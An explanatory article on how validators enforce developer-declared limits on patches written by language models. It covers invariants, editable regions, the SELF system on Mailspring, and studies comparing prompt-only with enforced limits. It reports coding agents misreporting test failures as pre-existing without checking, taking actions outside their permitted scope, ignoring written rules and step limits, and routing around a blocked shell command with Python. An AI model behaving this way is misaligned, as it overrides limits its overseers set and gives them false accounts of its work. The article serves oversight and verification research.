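# Developer-declared limits on program changes written by language models: what a validator can check and what it misses

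## What does the developer declare, and what does the validator decide?

A patch is a proposed change to a program's source code, usually written as a diff, a short text that lists the lines to delete and the lines to add. Large language models, the systems behind coding assistants and coding agents, now write many patches. A developer can limit these patches in advance by declaring which properties of the program must keep holding, what purposes the program may serve, which parts a patch may edit, and how much one patch may change. A validator, which is a procedure outside the model, checks each patch against those limits and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect.

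Much of the case for a validator comes from the volume of AI-written changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had announced a goal of doubling output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests (changes submitted for merging into the shared code) with the company's "created by AI" label rose from almost zero to about 90%. Output per developer and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled both roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment. The share of merged changes that developers reverted did not rise, so there is no sign of a collapse in quality, but people were probably checking less closely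 what they merged.

That company pays for AI tools without a cap, and the share is lower elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it studied. The true share is at least that high, because code that a developer pastes in from a model may leave no trace. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, to roughly half the rate of early 2024.

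Some patches would hardly reach a human reviewer at all. Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026), in *User-Guided Evolution*, give an economic reason to expect more of these. A software provider builds a feature only if the users who want it together cover its cost, and a wish peculiar to one user rarely passes that test. Cheap code generation lowers the threshold, so a change for a single user can become worth making. Programs that crash while running are another case. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, study models that inspect a paused, crashed process and write code to get it going again. Their example is vLLM, software that serves language models to many users at once: in older versions one malformed image, a single pixel in size, could bring down the server and every other request with it. A model on the spot could reject the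 one bad request and save the rest. (Strictly, such code repairs the program's live data and leaves the source alone, so it is a close relative of a patch.)

In much the same way across these schemes, the developer declares limits, the model proposes a change, and the validator decides whether the change is allowed. In the reference architecture of Dong and colleagues, which they tried on the e-mail client Mailspring, the application's owner declares an "adaptation envelope", a coding agent looks for a change inside it, and a kernel that the agent cannot modify checks the result. The envelope can limit where edits fall and what the code may do, such as opening network connections, and can set architectural and business rules that the code must follow.

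Research on self-adaptive software, meaning programs that adjust themselves while they run, has long used a similar split. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a managed system, which does the work that users care about, and a managing system, which monitors it, analyses the situation, plans a change and executes the plan. A language model can do much of the planning, and the validator checks the plan before the managing system executes it.

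### The four declarations

Consider a shop's refund function:

```
if refunded + amount ≤ paid:
    refunded += amount
    pay(customer, amount)
```

All sums are in whole cents. `paid` is what the customer paid for an order, `refunded` is what the shop has returned so far, and `amount` is what the customer asks for now. We assume that the rest of the program calls this function only with a positive `amount`, because an amount of −500 would pass the test on the first line and could take `refunded` below zero.

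A declared invariant is a property that the developer states must hold before and after every accepted patch. Here it is 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, so the shop never records a refund larger than the payment. A declared goal is a purpose that the developer has said the program may pursue, here "settle refund requests". The editable region is the set of files, functions or lines that a patch may change, here only the refund function. The size limit caps how much one patch may change, measured in lines, characters, files or edits to the syntax tree (the structured form a compiler builds from the text). The limit for the refund function is ten changed lines, and a replaced line counts as one deletion and one addition.

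A plain list of files is often too crude to define the editable region, even though this looks like the simplest of the four. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) gives each file one of four roles: editable files, which the agent may change; inspect-only files, which it may read as evidence; protected files, which it must leave alone; and required files, which the task ought to touch, such as a regression test not mentioned in the request. The region can also be very small. *CodeMechanic* (2026) deals with programs that read or write outside the bounds of an object in memory, and it confines the model to a guard at the place of the crash. It does this because an agent that can choose any fix can make a known attack fail by altering unrelated functionality, which a human then has to discover if the tests aren't thorough.

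### The acceptance rule

Let P be the current program and Q the program after the patch. Write R for the editable region, k for the size limit, 𝓘 for the set of declared invariants and G for the set of declared goals. The validator accepts Q as a replacement for P under this condition:

$$\text{accept}(P,Q) \iff \text{parses}(Q) \;\land\; \text{edits}(P,Q) \subseteq R \;\land\; \text{size}(P,Q) \le k \;\land\; (\forall I \in \mathcal{I}:\ Q \models I) \;\land\; \text{Goals}(Q) \subseteq G$$

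The notation Q ⊨ I means that Q never finishes a call in a state that violates the invariant I, whatever inputs it receives. The other conditions are that Q is a grammatical program, that every edit lies in R, that the change is no larger than k, and that Q serves no purpose outside the declared set.

Suppose the model proposes to work out the refundable remainder first, perhaps so that a later version can show it to the customer:

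```
remaining = paid - refunded
if amount ≤ remaining:
    refunded += amount
    pay(customer, amount)
```

The new text parses, and every edit falls inside the function. The diff deletes one line and adds two, which makes three changed lines against a limit of ten. For the invariant, take any state in which 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid. If `amount` exceeds `paid - refunded`, the function leaves `refunded` as it was. Otherwise the new value is refunded + amount, which is at most `paid` because amount ≤ paid − refunded, and at least zero because `amount` is positive. As for the goal, the function makes the same payments to the same customers as before, since in whole numbers amount ≤ paid − refunded exactly when refunded + amount ≤ paid. If P pursued only the declared goal, so does Q. The validator accepts. (With fractions in floating-point arithmetic, rounding could make the two tests disagree, which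 is one reason to count in cents.)

These checks need different kinds of evidence. The validator needs only the text of Q and a grammar to check whether Q parses. The region and the size limit apply to the change from the old version to the new one, not to Q alone, so the validator can check both by comparing the two files. The invariant is a property of program states, which are the values that variables hold as the program runs, so the text matters only for the states it leads to.

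The goal condition doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. In the argument above, nobody had to work out what Goals(Q) is, because Q behaves exactly like P. If Q gains a line that e-mails the customer an advertisement after each refund, the two programs no longer behave the same, and somebody has to judge whether advertising is part of settling refund requests.

Tan and colleagues built HealGuard, a guardrail that checks both the text of the model's code and the program state the code leaves behind. The developer declares protected operations, such as deleting a file or running a security check. Before the code runs, a gate inspects its syntax tree and rejects forbidden constructs. A second analysis then traces the values the code has changed to see whether they can reach a protected operation later. In their example, which uses the image library Pillow, an agent can get a crashed program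 running again by switching on an option that permits truncated images. This single assignment looks harmless, but it also makes Pillow skip some of its later integrity checks. Of 545 runs that passed their target test, HealGuard flagged 95 because a changed value might reach a protected operation. The true number is probably smaller, because HealGuard also flagged 68% of the safe cases in a controlled trial.

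Each condition in the rule raises its own problem. For the grammatical condition, the patch must apply to P before there is a Q to parse. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes pipelines that address this by requiring the model to output only a diff or a replacement snippet. The software then applies the patch, compiles and tests the program, and tries again until a patch succeeds or time runs out. Models do not always follow the required format.

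*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested eight models and found that, on average, 37.5% of the patches they wrote in a single turn failed to apply. Some had the wrong line counts in the diff's headers, and others contained stray prose or ellipses. After receiving the tool's error message, the models could in most cases produce a patch that applied. These failures do little harm because a patch that doesn't apply leaves the program unchanged.

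The remaining conditions fail in less visible ways. A region check shows where the edits are, but an edit can affect code outside the region, because other parts of the shop's program also read `refunded`. A line count doesn't measure what the lines do, so changing ≤ to ≥ in the refund test counts as replacing one line. An invariant must hold in every state the program can reach. There are usually too many states to test one by one, so the validator must either find a proof or test only a sample. Goals(Q) has no standard definition.

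Because the rule joins its conditions with "and", adding a condition can only make the validator reject more patches. None of the five conditions requires Q to do what somebody asked for, though *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* partly addresses this with its "required" files. A false accept is a patch that passes the validator but breaks something the developer meant to protect. It can result from errors in checking, or from correctly checking a declaration that doesn't fully capture what the developer meant.

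### Earlier schemes

Declared invariants are much older than language models. They entered everyday programming through design by contract, the method behind the Eiffel programming language. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) gives each routine a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the routine must guarantee. The positive `amount` in the refund example is a precondition. Meyer also describes class invariants, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, which apply to every object of a class. A class invariant must hold as soon as an object is created, and every routine that outside callers can use must preserve it, though it may fail temporarily while a routine is running.

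In introducing the method, Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* gives the example 0 ≤ count ≤ capacity for a table of limited size, which has the same form as the refund invariant. It also describes invariants as constraints that "must also apply to subsequent changes" of a class. For one such change, redefining an inherited routine, Meyer has a rule that relates the new version to the old. The programmer may demand less of the routine's callers or promise them more, but may not demand more or promise less. In Eiffel, though, a person wrote the change, and violating an invariant at run time led at most to an exception.

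In *Automatic Detection and Repair of Errors in Data Structures* (2003), Demsky and Rinard used declared constraints to repair a program's data, not its code. In their example, two files on a disk share a block, which violates a declared constraint that each block belong to at most one file's chain. The tool cuts one of the links, which restores the constraint but truncates a file, whose recorded length may then be wrong. Demsky and Rinard point out that a developer who cares about the length can declare a constraint on it too. They aimed only to make the data consistent enough for the program to continue, not necessarily to recover the data a correct program would have left. The tool also favoured repairs that change the existing data least. This was an early form of the size limit, but it was a preference with no fixed maximum.

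Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software*, used learned invariants instead of developer declarations. Their system, ClearView, observed normal runs of a program and recorded properties that held every time. After a failure, it generated patches to force a violated property to hold again, tried them in the running program, and kept the one that worked best. Hired attackers used ten exploits against computers running Firefox. ClearView blocked all ten and found patches that kept the browser working for seven of them, and for two more after Perkins and colleagues changed the configuration. Learned invariants save the developer the work of writing them, but they record what a program has done so far, which may differ from what it must do. If no customer in the observed runs received a refund of more than 50 euros, ClearView could learn refunded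 ≤ 5000 as an invariant, and enforcing it would deny a full refund to the first customer owed more. ClearView also judged its patches after installing them, whereas a validator decides beforehand.

Patching a program while it runs also raises the question of what must hold during the switch. *A multi-level model for self-adaptive systems* (Merelli, Paoletti and Tesei, 2012) describes a system that moves from one set of constraints to another. During the move neither set applies, but a separate invariant has to hold until the system reaches a state that the new constraints allow. In the refund function, if Q replaces P after `refunded += amount` but before `pay(customer, amount)`, and the interrupted call never resumes, the shop has recorded a refund that it never paid, even though the declared invariant still holds. Switching only between calls avoids this problem.

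In the experimental language Spyder, the programmer declares invariants and the compiler writes the code that restores them. *Targeted Synthesis for Programming with Data Invariants* (Sarracino, Barke and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a household budget in which each weekly figure must equal seven times the daily one. Suppose a salary is 100 a day and 700 a week, and the programmer's code raises the daily figure by 10%, to 110. The compiler should then set the weekly figure to 770. Resetting the daily figure to 100 would also satisfy the invariant, but it would undo the raise. To rule this out, the compiler needs a frame condition, a statement of what a change must leave as it was. Spyder gets one from a simple check on the program text, which forbids the compiler's patch from assigning to a variable that the programmer has changed in the same block of code.

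*SEALS* (Jouneaux, Barais and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite default and blocks every adaptation that nobody has expressly allowed. It is a framework for languages whose interpreters adapt as programs run. The language's designer writes a "correctness envelope", the set of acceptable variations. In the paper's loop example, an adaptation may change the step but not its sign, so that the loop cannot run the wrong way. Changing the step from 1 to 1,000 is therefore allowed, though it skips nearly every iteration. The designer may want this, since one of the paper's test languages trades accuracy for speed, but in a loop that pays refunds it would leave nearly all of them unpaid.

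These older systems could make only a narrow range of changes. Spyder's compiler searched for code to satisfy one equation, and an adaptation in SEALS could call only the methods the designer had written. A language model can put any text inside the editable region, so the validator has to rule out changes that the older systems could never have produced.

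## How does a request become an accepted patch in a working system?

SELF, a reference architecture by Dong and colleagues at Siemens and Saarland University, covers the whole process from a user's request to running code. They built it into Mailspring, an open-source desktop e-mail client written largely in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, on top of Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Mailspring users post feature ideas on its community forum and vote on them. One idea, with 15 votes, was a custom notification sound. SELF produced a patch for it that passed every check, but the sound did not play.

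### Seven steps

The user describes what they want in ordinary words, in a panel inside Mailspring (step 1). The panel shows no source code and no diffs, because Dong and colleagues did not want users to have to become developers. In step 2, a research agent, a language model that can read the code but not change it, works out what the user wants and decides whether SELF may build it. If something essential is missing, it asks the user first.

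A refusal carries one of three labels. An out-of-scope request does not belong in an e-mail client. A harmful one conflicts with security, privacy or safety. An infeasible one may be legitimate, but SELF cannot build it properly without changing code it is not allowed to modify.

If the request is admissible, the research agent writes a brief with its interpretation of the request's intent, the relevant parts of the program, its assumptions and the criteria the result must meet. The kernel, a control program that runs beside Mailspring as a separate process, selects the checks the patch must pass and sends the job to a sandbox (step 3). There, a developer agent reads the relevant code and writes the patch on its own branch of the repository (step 4). It has tools for reading and editing files, but no shell or network access. Both agents run on GPT-6.1 Sol through GitHub Copilot. For the notification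 sound, the developer agent added 136 lines of feature code, including a menu for picking the sound, and 295 lines of tests.

In step 5 the kernel checks the finished patch. If a check fails, the kernel returns the error messages to the developer agent, which can try again up to ten times. The notification patch needed two repairs. The kernel then saves the patch as a checkpoint in the version-control system Git, with a record of its origin and the checks it passed (step 6). Finally, it packages the changed files as a release, runs a quick smoke test on it, and switches a pointer so that Mailspring loads the new files instead of the old ones (step 7). Most patches need only a window reload, and some need a restart. For the notification sound, all this took 6 minutes and 15 seconds.

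A user who dislikes the result can undo it, which moves the pointer back and adds a new checkpoint, so the history stays complete. Undoing a patch restores the software but may not reverse what the software did in the meantime, such as sending a message or deleting mail.

### Why check both the request and the code?

The kernel checks the request against the developer's limits in step 2, then checks the code against them in step 5. Very different programs can produce the outcome a request describes, so only the code shows which approach the agent chose. For example, a notification sound is harmless, but an agent could add one by loosening a security setting or using a flawed library.

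It is often hard to tell from code what it is for. A function that sends one message to a thousand addresses looks much the same whether the message is a newsletter or a phishing attempt, but the request may state the purpose openly. Checking the request also saves time, since in the experiment SELF took between 15 and 65 seconds to refuse a request and several minutes to build a patch.

SELF therefore splits the acceptance rule between two stages. It checks the declared goal at admission, and the editable region and the properties of the code at verification. In the Mailspring version, no automated check re-examines the purpose of the finished code. Dong and colleagues examined this by hand, using each patched client with a test account.

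*ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) uses a different order. It writes the new function straight away, runs it in a sandbox and shows the user how it behaves. Developers look for security weaknesses and hidden defects later, before a wider release. ReqEvolve solved 89.2% of 72 test cases at the first attempt, but these cases added Python functions of about 62 lines to programs of at most 3,100 lines, so we can't infer much from this result about a program like Mailspring. This order makes sense when the user mainly wants to find out whether an idea is any good, but it is harder to defend for code that will run alongside someone's private mail.

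### What the adaptation envelope contains

The envelope contains four kinds of limits. Location constraints name the paths, modules or call sites that a patch may or may not change. Capability constraints forbid operations such as starting another program, wherever the code is. Architectural constraints include rules about which modules may depend on which others. Domain constraints follow from the application's purpose and from rules such as a privacy policy. One plain sentence can be enough to state them, such as "A pricing application should help its users calculate prices and should not turn into a video player."

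For Mailspring, the domain constraint requires the program to remain an e-mail client. SELF may admit requests that improve e-mail functions, usability, accessibility, performance or reliability. It must refuse any request that would read credentials, extract mail in bulk or weaken SELF's own controls.

The editable region consists of the TypeScript code for the application and its interface, Mailspring's internal packages, the styles and the related tests. The agent may not change the synchronisation engine (a native program that exchanges mail with the servers), Electron's main process, the external libraries, the build and test infrastructure, or SELF itself. Mailspring already kept these parts in separate directories, so a few path patterns were enough to define the region. This step could take much more work in a program that mixes them together.

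The kernel checks each edit before applying it and rejects any edit outside the permitted paths. It also checks which modules the new code imports. A patch may import Mailspring's own modules, the libraries Mailspring already uses and a selection of harmless runtime modules, but not modules for networking, starting other processes or asynchronous file access. The kernel also rejects any import whose module name the program computes while running, such as `require("n" + "et")`, which would load the networking module `net` although that name appears nowhere in the text.

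After each edit to a TypeScript file, the kernel runs the linter ESLint, which searches source code for suspicious patterns. The security rules reject code that runs text as a program, starts another process, or opens a file whose path is not written out in the code. ESLint fixes some problems automatically.

The kernel runs slower checks only after the agent has finished editing, because running every test after every edit would take far longer, although it would find errors sooner. It repeats the import and lint checks, runs the type checker to find values used in ways their declared types don't allow, and runs Mailspring's full test suite. If one of these tools is missing or breaks down, the patch fails. The kernel repeats the whole validation just before it saves the checkpoint.

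SELF sets no limit on patch size. The developer agent has ten minutes and an instruction to make the smallest change that does the job, but nothing outside the model measures the patch's size. The patches that SELF activated added between 2 and 542 lines of feature code.

Harmful code could still pass all of these checks. The import rule bars the networking module, but it has to allow Mailspring's own modules, or the agent could build almost nothing. Dong and colleagues state that permitted code can reach Mailspring's functions for network requests and account data, so a patch could send data to a stranger through one of these modules without a forbidden import. The rule is useful because it blocks direct access to the network, but it doesn't enforce "no network access".

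### The 184 old findings

The security rules caused trouble in practice because they produced 184 findings in Mailspring's existing code. Some of these may be false positives, since the documentation of *eslint-plugin-security*, the add-on that supplies the rules, warns of many that a person has to sort out. One of its 14 rules flags assignments that involve `variable[key]`, an expression that is common in JavaScript.

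ESLint checks whole files, so an agent that edited one line failed if the file had an old finding elsewhere. The agent couldn't fix the finding because rewriting old code was not part of its task. Agents repeatedly got stuck this way.

The acceptance rule has the same problem whenever the current program P already violates a declared property. If the validator insists that the new program Q satisfy the property, it must reject even a patch that only corrects a comment. If the developer drops the property, new violations get in as well. Dong and colleagues solved this with a baseline. Write F(P) for the set of findings in the old program and F(Q) for those in the new one. Instead of requiring F(Q) to be empty, the kernel requires

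$$F(Q) \subseteq F(P)$$

so that a patch may leave old findings where they are but may not add any. The kernel records F(P) before the agent starts. The import check works in the same way and looks only at imports that the patch adds.

With a recorded baseline, the validator also doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what was already broken. Agents seldom check this themselves. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build programs feature by feature, 367 stages of work ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there already, but it had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those cases.

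To apply the baseline, the kernel has to determine whether a finding in Q is the same as one in P. It can't rely on line numbers, because edits shift them. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a built-in baseline that instead stores only a count for each file and rule. If a file had two findings of one kind and now has five, ESLint reports all five, because the count doesn't show which are new. This is inconvenient for the developer but safe. More seriously, a validator that relied on these counts would pass a patch that removes one old finding and adds a new one of the same kind in the same file, because the count would still be two.

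Even exact matching would miss some dangers. Suppose the baseline already lists an old function that opens whatever file path it receives, and a patch calls this function with a path taken from an incoming e-mail. The new code contains only an ordinary function call, so the linter may report nothing new, even though a stranger can now choose which file Mailspring opens. Mailspring's developers remain responsible for the old findings, because a later patch can use any code they leave unfixed in a new way.

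### The experiment on 28 requests

Dong and colleagues took 15 requests from Mailspring's forum, in order of votes as of 29 October 2026. Each had to be clear, concern an everyday feature, and lead to a visible change in the client that Mailspring didn't already offer, but they did not screen for difficulty. Another eight requests were ideas that Mailspring's maintainers had turned down. Dong and colleagues wrote the last five themselves, in the style of an ordinary user, as requests that SELF ought to refuse: a weather radar in the sidebar, cryptocurrency mining in the background, a file server open to the internet, a switch to turn off SELF's security checks, and a tool for mass-mailing a fake Microsoft login page.

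| Source of the requests | Submitted | Admitted | Activated | Worked as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community forum | 15 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Declined by maintainers | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SELF admitted 13 of the 23 genuine requests and activated patches for 12 of them. Ten of those patches worked as asked. The other admitted request, for a junk filter that learns from the user, ran past the ten-minute limit, so SELF discarded the work. The median time from request to running patch was seven minutes, excluding time spent waiting for the user's answers. The fastest took just over three minutes and the slowest more than fourteen.

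Most of the changes were small, with a median of 144 added lines of feature code and about twice as many lines of tests. One change let users reply from a different account, which they had requested for years. Mailspring could already move a draft between accounts, so the agent only had to rewrite a single condition. This was the only patch to pass validation on the first try. The other 11 needed at least one repair, but none needed more than three of the ten permitted rounds. Without the checks, nearly every patch would have gone in with an error that Mailspring's own tools could detect.

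SELF refused all five adversarial requests within 24 seconds. It refused them at admission, so the experiment did not test how well the code checks would stop a hostile patch. The requests were also openly adversarial, and there were only five of them. If SELF let such requests through with probability p, independently each time, it would refuse five in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is still about 5% when p is 0.45. Even a system that admitted nearly half of such requests could therefore have produced the same result. SELF was not simply refusing everything unusual, though, as it labelled none of the 23 genuine requests out-of-scope or harmful.

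The other figures also call for caution. Each request ran only once, and a language model may write a different patch the next time. All the data came from one application and one model. Every run also started from a clean copy of Mailspring, whereas a real user would add new patches on top of earlier ones. Of the 12 activated patches, 7 changed the same configuration file and 3 changed the same sidebar module, so a user who wanted several of them could run into conflicts.

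### Accepted patches that did not help

The developer agent's tests for the notification sound simulated the playback, and they passed. In the real client, Mailspring's content security policy blocked the user's sound file. This policy lists the sources from which a window may load scripts, sounds and other material, and Electron's security checklist recommends making it restrictive. The policy worked properly, but the tests missed the problem because the simulation did not include it.

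The other partial failure was support for Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. The envelope did not allow the agent to add a library, so it reused a simple parser that Mailspring already contained. The tests confirmed that basic styling worked but did not detect that tables, task lists and strikethrough failed.

Dong and colleagues trace both failures to the fact that an agent's tests share the assumptions of its code. Other experiments point the same way. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do, or had tested a helper or stand-in instead, in 75.3% of the failed runs. In one example, an internal routine for merging data passed the agent's test while the live service went on using the old behaviour. (The figure covers failures only, so we can't tell how often successful agents skipped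 the same checks and were lucky.)

*FeatureArc* offers a more direct comparison, using 161 groups of attempts at the same stage of the same task. In each group, the agent's own tests passed at the end of some attempts and failed at the end of others. The average pass rate on tests hidden from the agents was 52.9% where the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% where they failed. An agent's passing tests are therefore only weak evidence that the feature works. One reason is that the agent writes its tests to fit its own code. If it gives a function the wrong parameters, its tests will use the same wrong parameters, and only tests written by someone else will fail.

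Mailspring's own test suite was written without the agent's assumptions, but it is older than the feature. It can show that a patch hasn't broken anything the suite covers, but not that a new sound plays, because nobody had a reason to write that test before. Dong and colleagues suggest adding end-to-end tests, which operate the whole running client as a user would, and collecting feedback from users. They also say that when Mailspring publishes a new version, the agent's tests can help show whether an old patch still does what it did before.

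One patch did what the user requested but added nothing useful. The user wanted a button to check for new mail, an idea the maintainers had declined as redundant because new mail arrives automatically. SELF built the button, which works but has no visible effect. Dong and colleagues count it among the ten successes, so only nine patches gave users something they didn't already have. No check failed, because the envelope contained no rule against redundant features.

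The list of forbidden changes should not include everything the maintainers have declined. They had also declined a request to stop the dark theme from inverting the colours of images, because they considered the inversion intended behaviour. SELF removed eleven lines and added two, which preserved the colours of the user's images without changing anyone else's client. A maintainer who has to choose one behaviour for everybody has good reasons to refuse such a request, but most of those reasons don't apply when the change affects a single user.

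### A narrow boundary or a wide one?

SELF refused ten genuine requests, all of them infeasible under the envelope. Eight needed a change to the synchronisation engine and two needed a change to the main process. SELF did much worse when measured by votes than by the number of working patches. Five of the refused requests came from the community forum. They included the three most popular community requests and had 268 of the 413 votes (65%) cast for all 15. The eight community requests that SELF fulfilled completely had 117 votes (28%).

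Much of this comes from a single request, an option to turn off the conversation view, which groups a message with its replies. It was the users' favourite, with 178 votes, and without it the blocked share falls to 90 of 235 votes, or 38%. The option needs more than a display setting because Mailspring's engine archives and labels whole conversations. SELF declined to produce what it called "an incomplete UI-only approximation".

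Mailspring's *How do I disable threading conversation view* explains that the program's predecessor, Nylas Mail, relied on a service that could only move or change whole conversations. Mailspring now connects to mail servers directly, and its developers consider a message-by-message view possible. A request to turn off threading is therefore infeasible only for an agent that isn't allowed to edit the engine.

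The strongest reason to keep the agent from editing the synchronisation engine is probably that undo could no longer be relied on to repair the damage. If a patch to the sidebar goes wrong, the user loses a few minutes restoring the previous version. A faulty patch to the engine could delete or misfile mail on the server, and restoring the old code would not bring the mail back. The security lint and the type checker also work on TypeScript, so the native engine would need its own checks. On this reasoning, the developer should let the agent edit only the parts where rollback can repair the damage, even if users most want changes elsewhere.

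A narrow boundary also weakens some of the patches that SELF accepts. The Markdown feature was incomplete because the agent could not add a better library. Users know they won't get a feature when SELF refuses the request, but they may not notice that an accepted feature is incomplete until they try something it doesn't support, such as inserting a table.

Dong and colleagues propose that the application's owner adjust the limits over time, using refused requests as evidence. This is why SELF distinguishes infeasible requests from out-of-scope ones. A request for a weather radar gives the owner no reason to change anything, but several popular requests that all fail at the same component suggest that the limits there are too tight. New risks or an incident can justify tightening the limits elsewhere. The owner can also make more requests feasible without opening the whole engine to the agent.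 For example, Mailspring's developers could add actions for single messages to the engine themselves and test them as usual. An agent might then be able to build the message-by-message view entirely in code it may already edit.

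## Is it enough to tell the model the limits?

SELF's instruction to make the smallest change is an advisory limit because nothing outside the model applies it, whereas its rule about editable paths is an enforced limit because the kernel applies it regardless of the model's output. A developer can make the same limit advisory by writing "change only the refund function" in the prompt, enforce it by giving the agent an editing tool that blocks writes anywhere else, or do both.

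Advisory limits take little effort to add, and they can cover qualities that no program measures well, such as readability. In experiments they often improve an agent's work considerably. But agents don't always follow them, and some make the work worse.

### How closely do agents follow written limits?

Many projects keep a context file, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions for any coding agent that works on the code. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 such instructions against the commits they applied to. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some but not others, so a developer who sees an agent follow some instructions learns little about whether it will follow the rest. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that compliance with the same policy also varied with the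 style in which it was written.

Agents do especially badly when a rule forbids the work entirely. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) covers four agents and the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that add a step, such as disclosing that AI wrote the code, but compliance was zero when the rules required them to refuse the task or hand it over. Part of the reason is that they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. However, quoting the prohibition to them raised refusals for only one agent, to 10%.

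It is also harder for a model to follow several limits at once than to follow one. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 programming tasks with about eight constraints each, including limits on which files to change and how much. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but met every scored requirement on only 19.0% of the tasks. Most of the failures concerned the order of work, tool use and reporting, so agents may follow limits on scope better than these averages suggest.

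The best evidence for telling the model the limits comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Three coding agents each carried out 128 operations tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. With the original requests, the agents made changes outside the permitted scope in 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the exact scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in one environment, owned by one user and belonging to one component. In 384 reruns, no agent proposed an action outside the scope. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, and the share of Claude Code's runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

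Much apparent disobedience therefore comes from missing information. Yang and colleagues recorded 143 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Enforcement software couldn't have applied those rules either, because nobody had declared them.

Even so, zero violations in 384 runs doesn't guarantee that the true rate is zero. If we treat the runs as independent, a true rate of almost 0.8%, or about eight violations per thousand patches, could still produce this result one time in twenty. Yang and colleagues also derived their scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. The study didn't test what happens when an attacker plants text that argues against the rule, whereas an enforced path check gives the same result whatever the model has read.

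### Boundary Contracts

*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* tests advisory limits on actual patches in a pilot study. Its Boundary Contracts list the editable, inspect-only, required and protected files for each task. Researchers at KPMG Korea took 40 maintenance tasks from a company repository with more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The same Codex-based agent did each task once with the contract and once without. Another agent wrote the contracts from general knowledge of the repository, without seeing the expected answers.

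| Result over 40 tasks | Request only | Request and contract |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with the required tests | 11 | 26 |

A strictly acceptable patch had all the required behaviour and tests, no blocking defect, and no sign that it might break something else. Reviewers judged this from the patches, without running the full test suite.

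The contract seems to have affected how widely the agent edited once it had found the right place, as well as helping it find the right files. When the researchers looked only at the 21 tasks in which both versions of the agent had changed at least one file in common, extra edits still fell from 29 to 9, and strictly acceptable patches rose from 7 to 11. However, the two versions may still have read different files along the way.

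Nothing stopped the agent from ignoring the contract, and the results don't show how often it did. The researchers recorded edits to protected files but published no separate count of them. The 22 extra edits don't provide that count, because an extra edit is one the answer key didn't expect, and the contract may have allowed it. The missing count is the most important number for a developer who needs a protected file to stay unchanged, though it hardly matters to one who cares mainly about better patches.

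Some patches failed because the contract was too narrow, and the researchers leave open what an agent should do when a boundary seems wrong. Suppose a rounding error in refunds comes from the function `pay`, which lies outside the editable region. The researchers describe three possible designs. The first bars the agent from crossing the boundary, so it must give up or work around the error inside the refund function. The second lets the agent ask a person or another agent to extend the boundary. The third lets the agent extend the boundary itself and record why.

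The last design turns an enforced limit back into advice, since the agent can cross the boundary whenever it finds a reason. Asking takes somebody's time, but it keeps the limit in force and shows the developer where the limit may be wrong. Some evidence suggests that asking helps. Qu and colleagues found out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which stops to ask the user, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three more permissive agents. These products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

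### The same limit in the prompt and in software

Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, used agents to translate a physics program from Fortran to C++. In each run, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. In eight runs, a control program called CodeScribe capped the number of steps and rejected forbidden commands. In three other runs, Claude Code received similar limits only in its prompt. Its writing phases often exceeded the step limit, and one took 67 steps when the limit was 30. No phase under CodeScribe exceeded its limit. The two setups used different agent software, so the way the limits were imposed may not explain the whole difference, but an agent can hardly overrun a counter that stops the program, whereas it can ignore a limit written in its prompt.

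CodeScribe also shows how narrow an enforced limit can be. When it blocked a shell command that an agent tried to use to read a table, the agent read the table with a line of Python, which was a permitted program. This was harmless, and Dhruv and colleagues had allowed Python on purpose. But if a developer had blocked the command to keep the agent from reading the table, the block would have failed.

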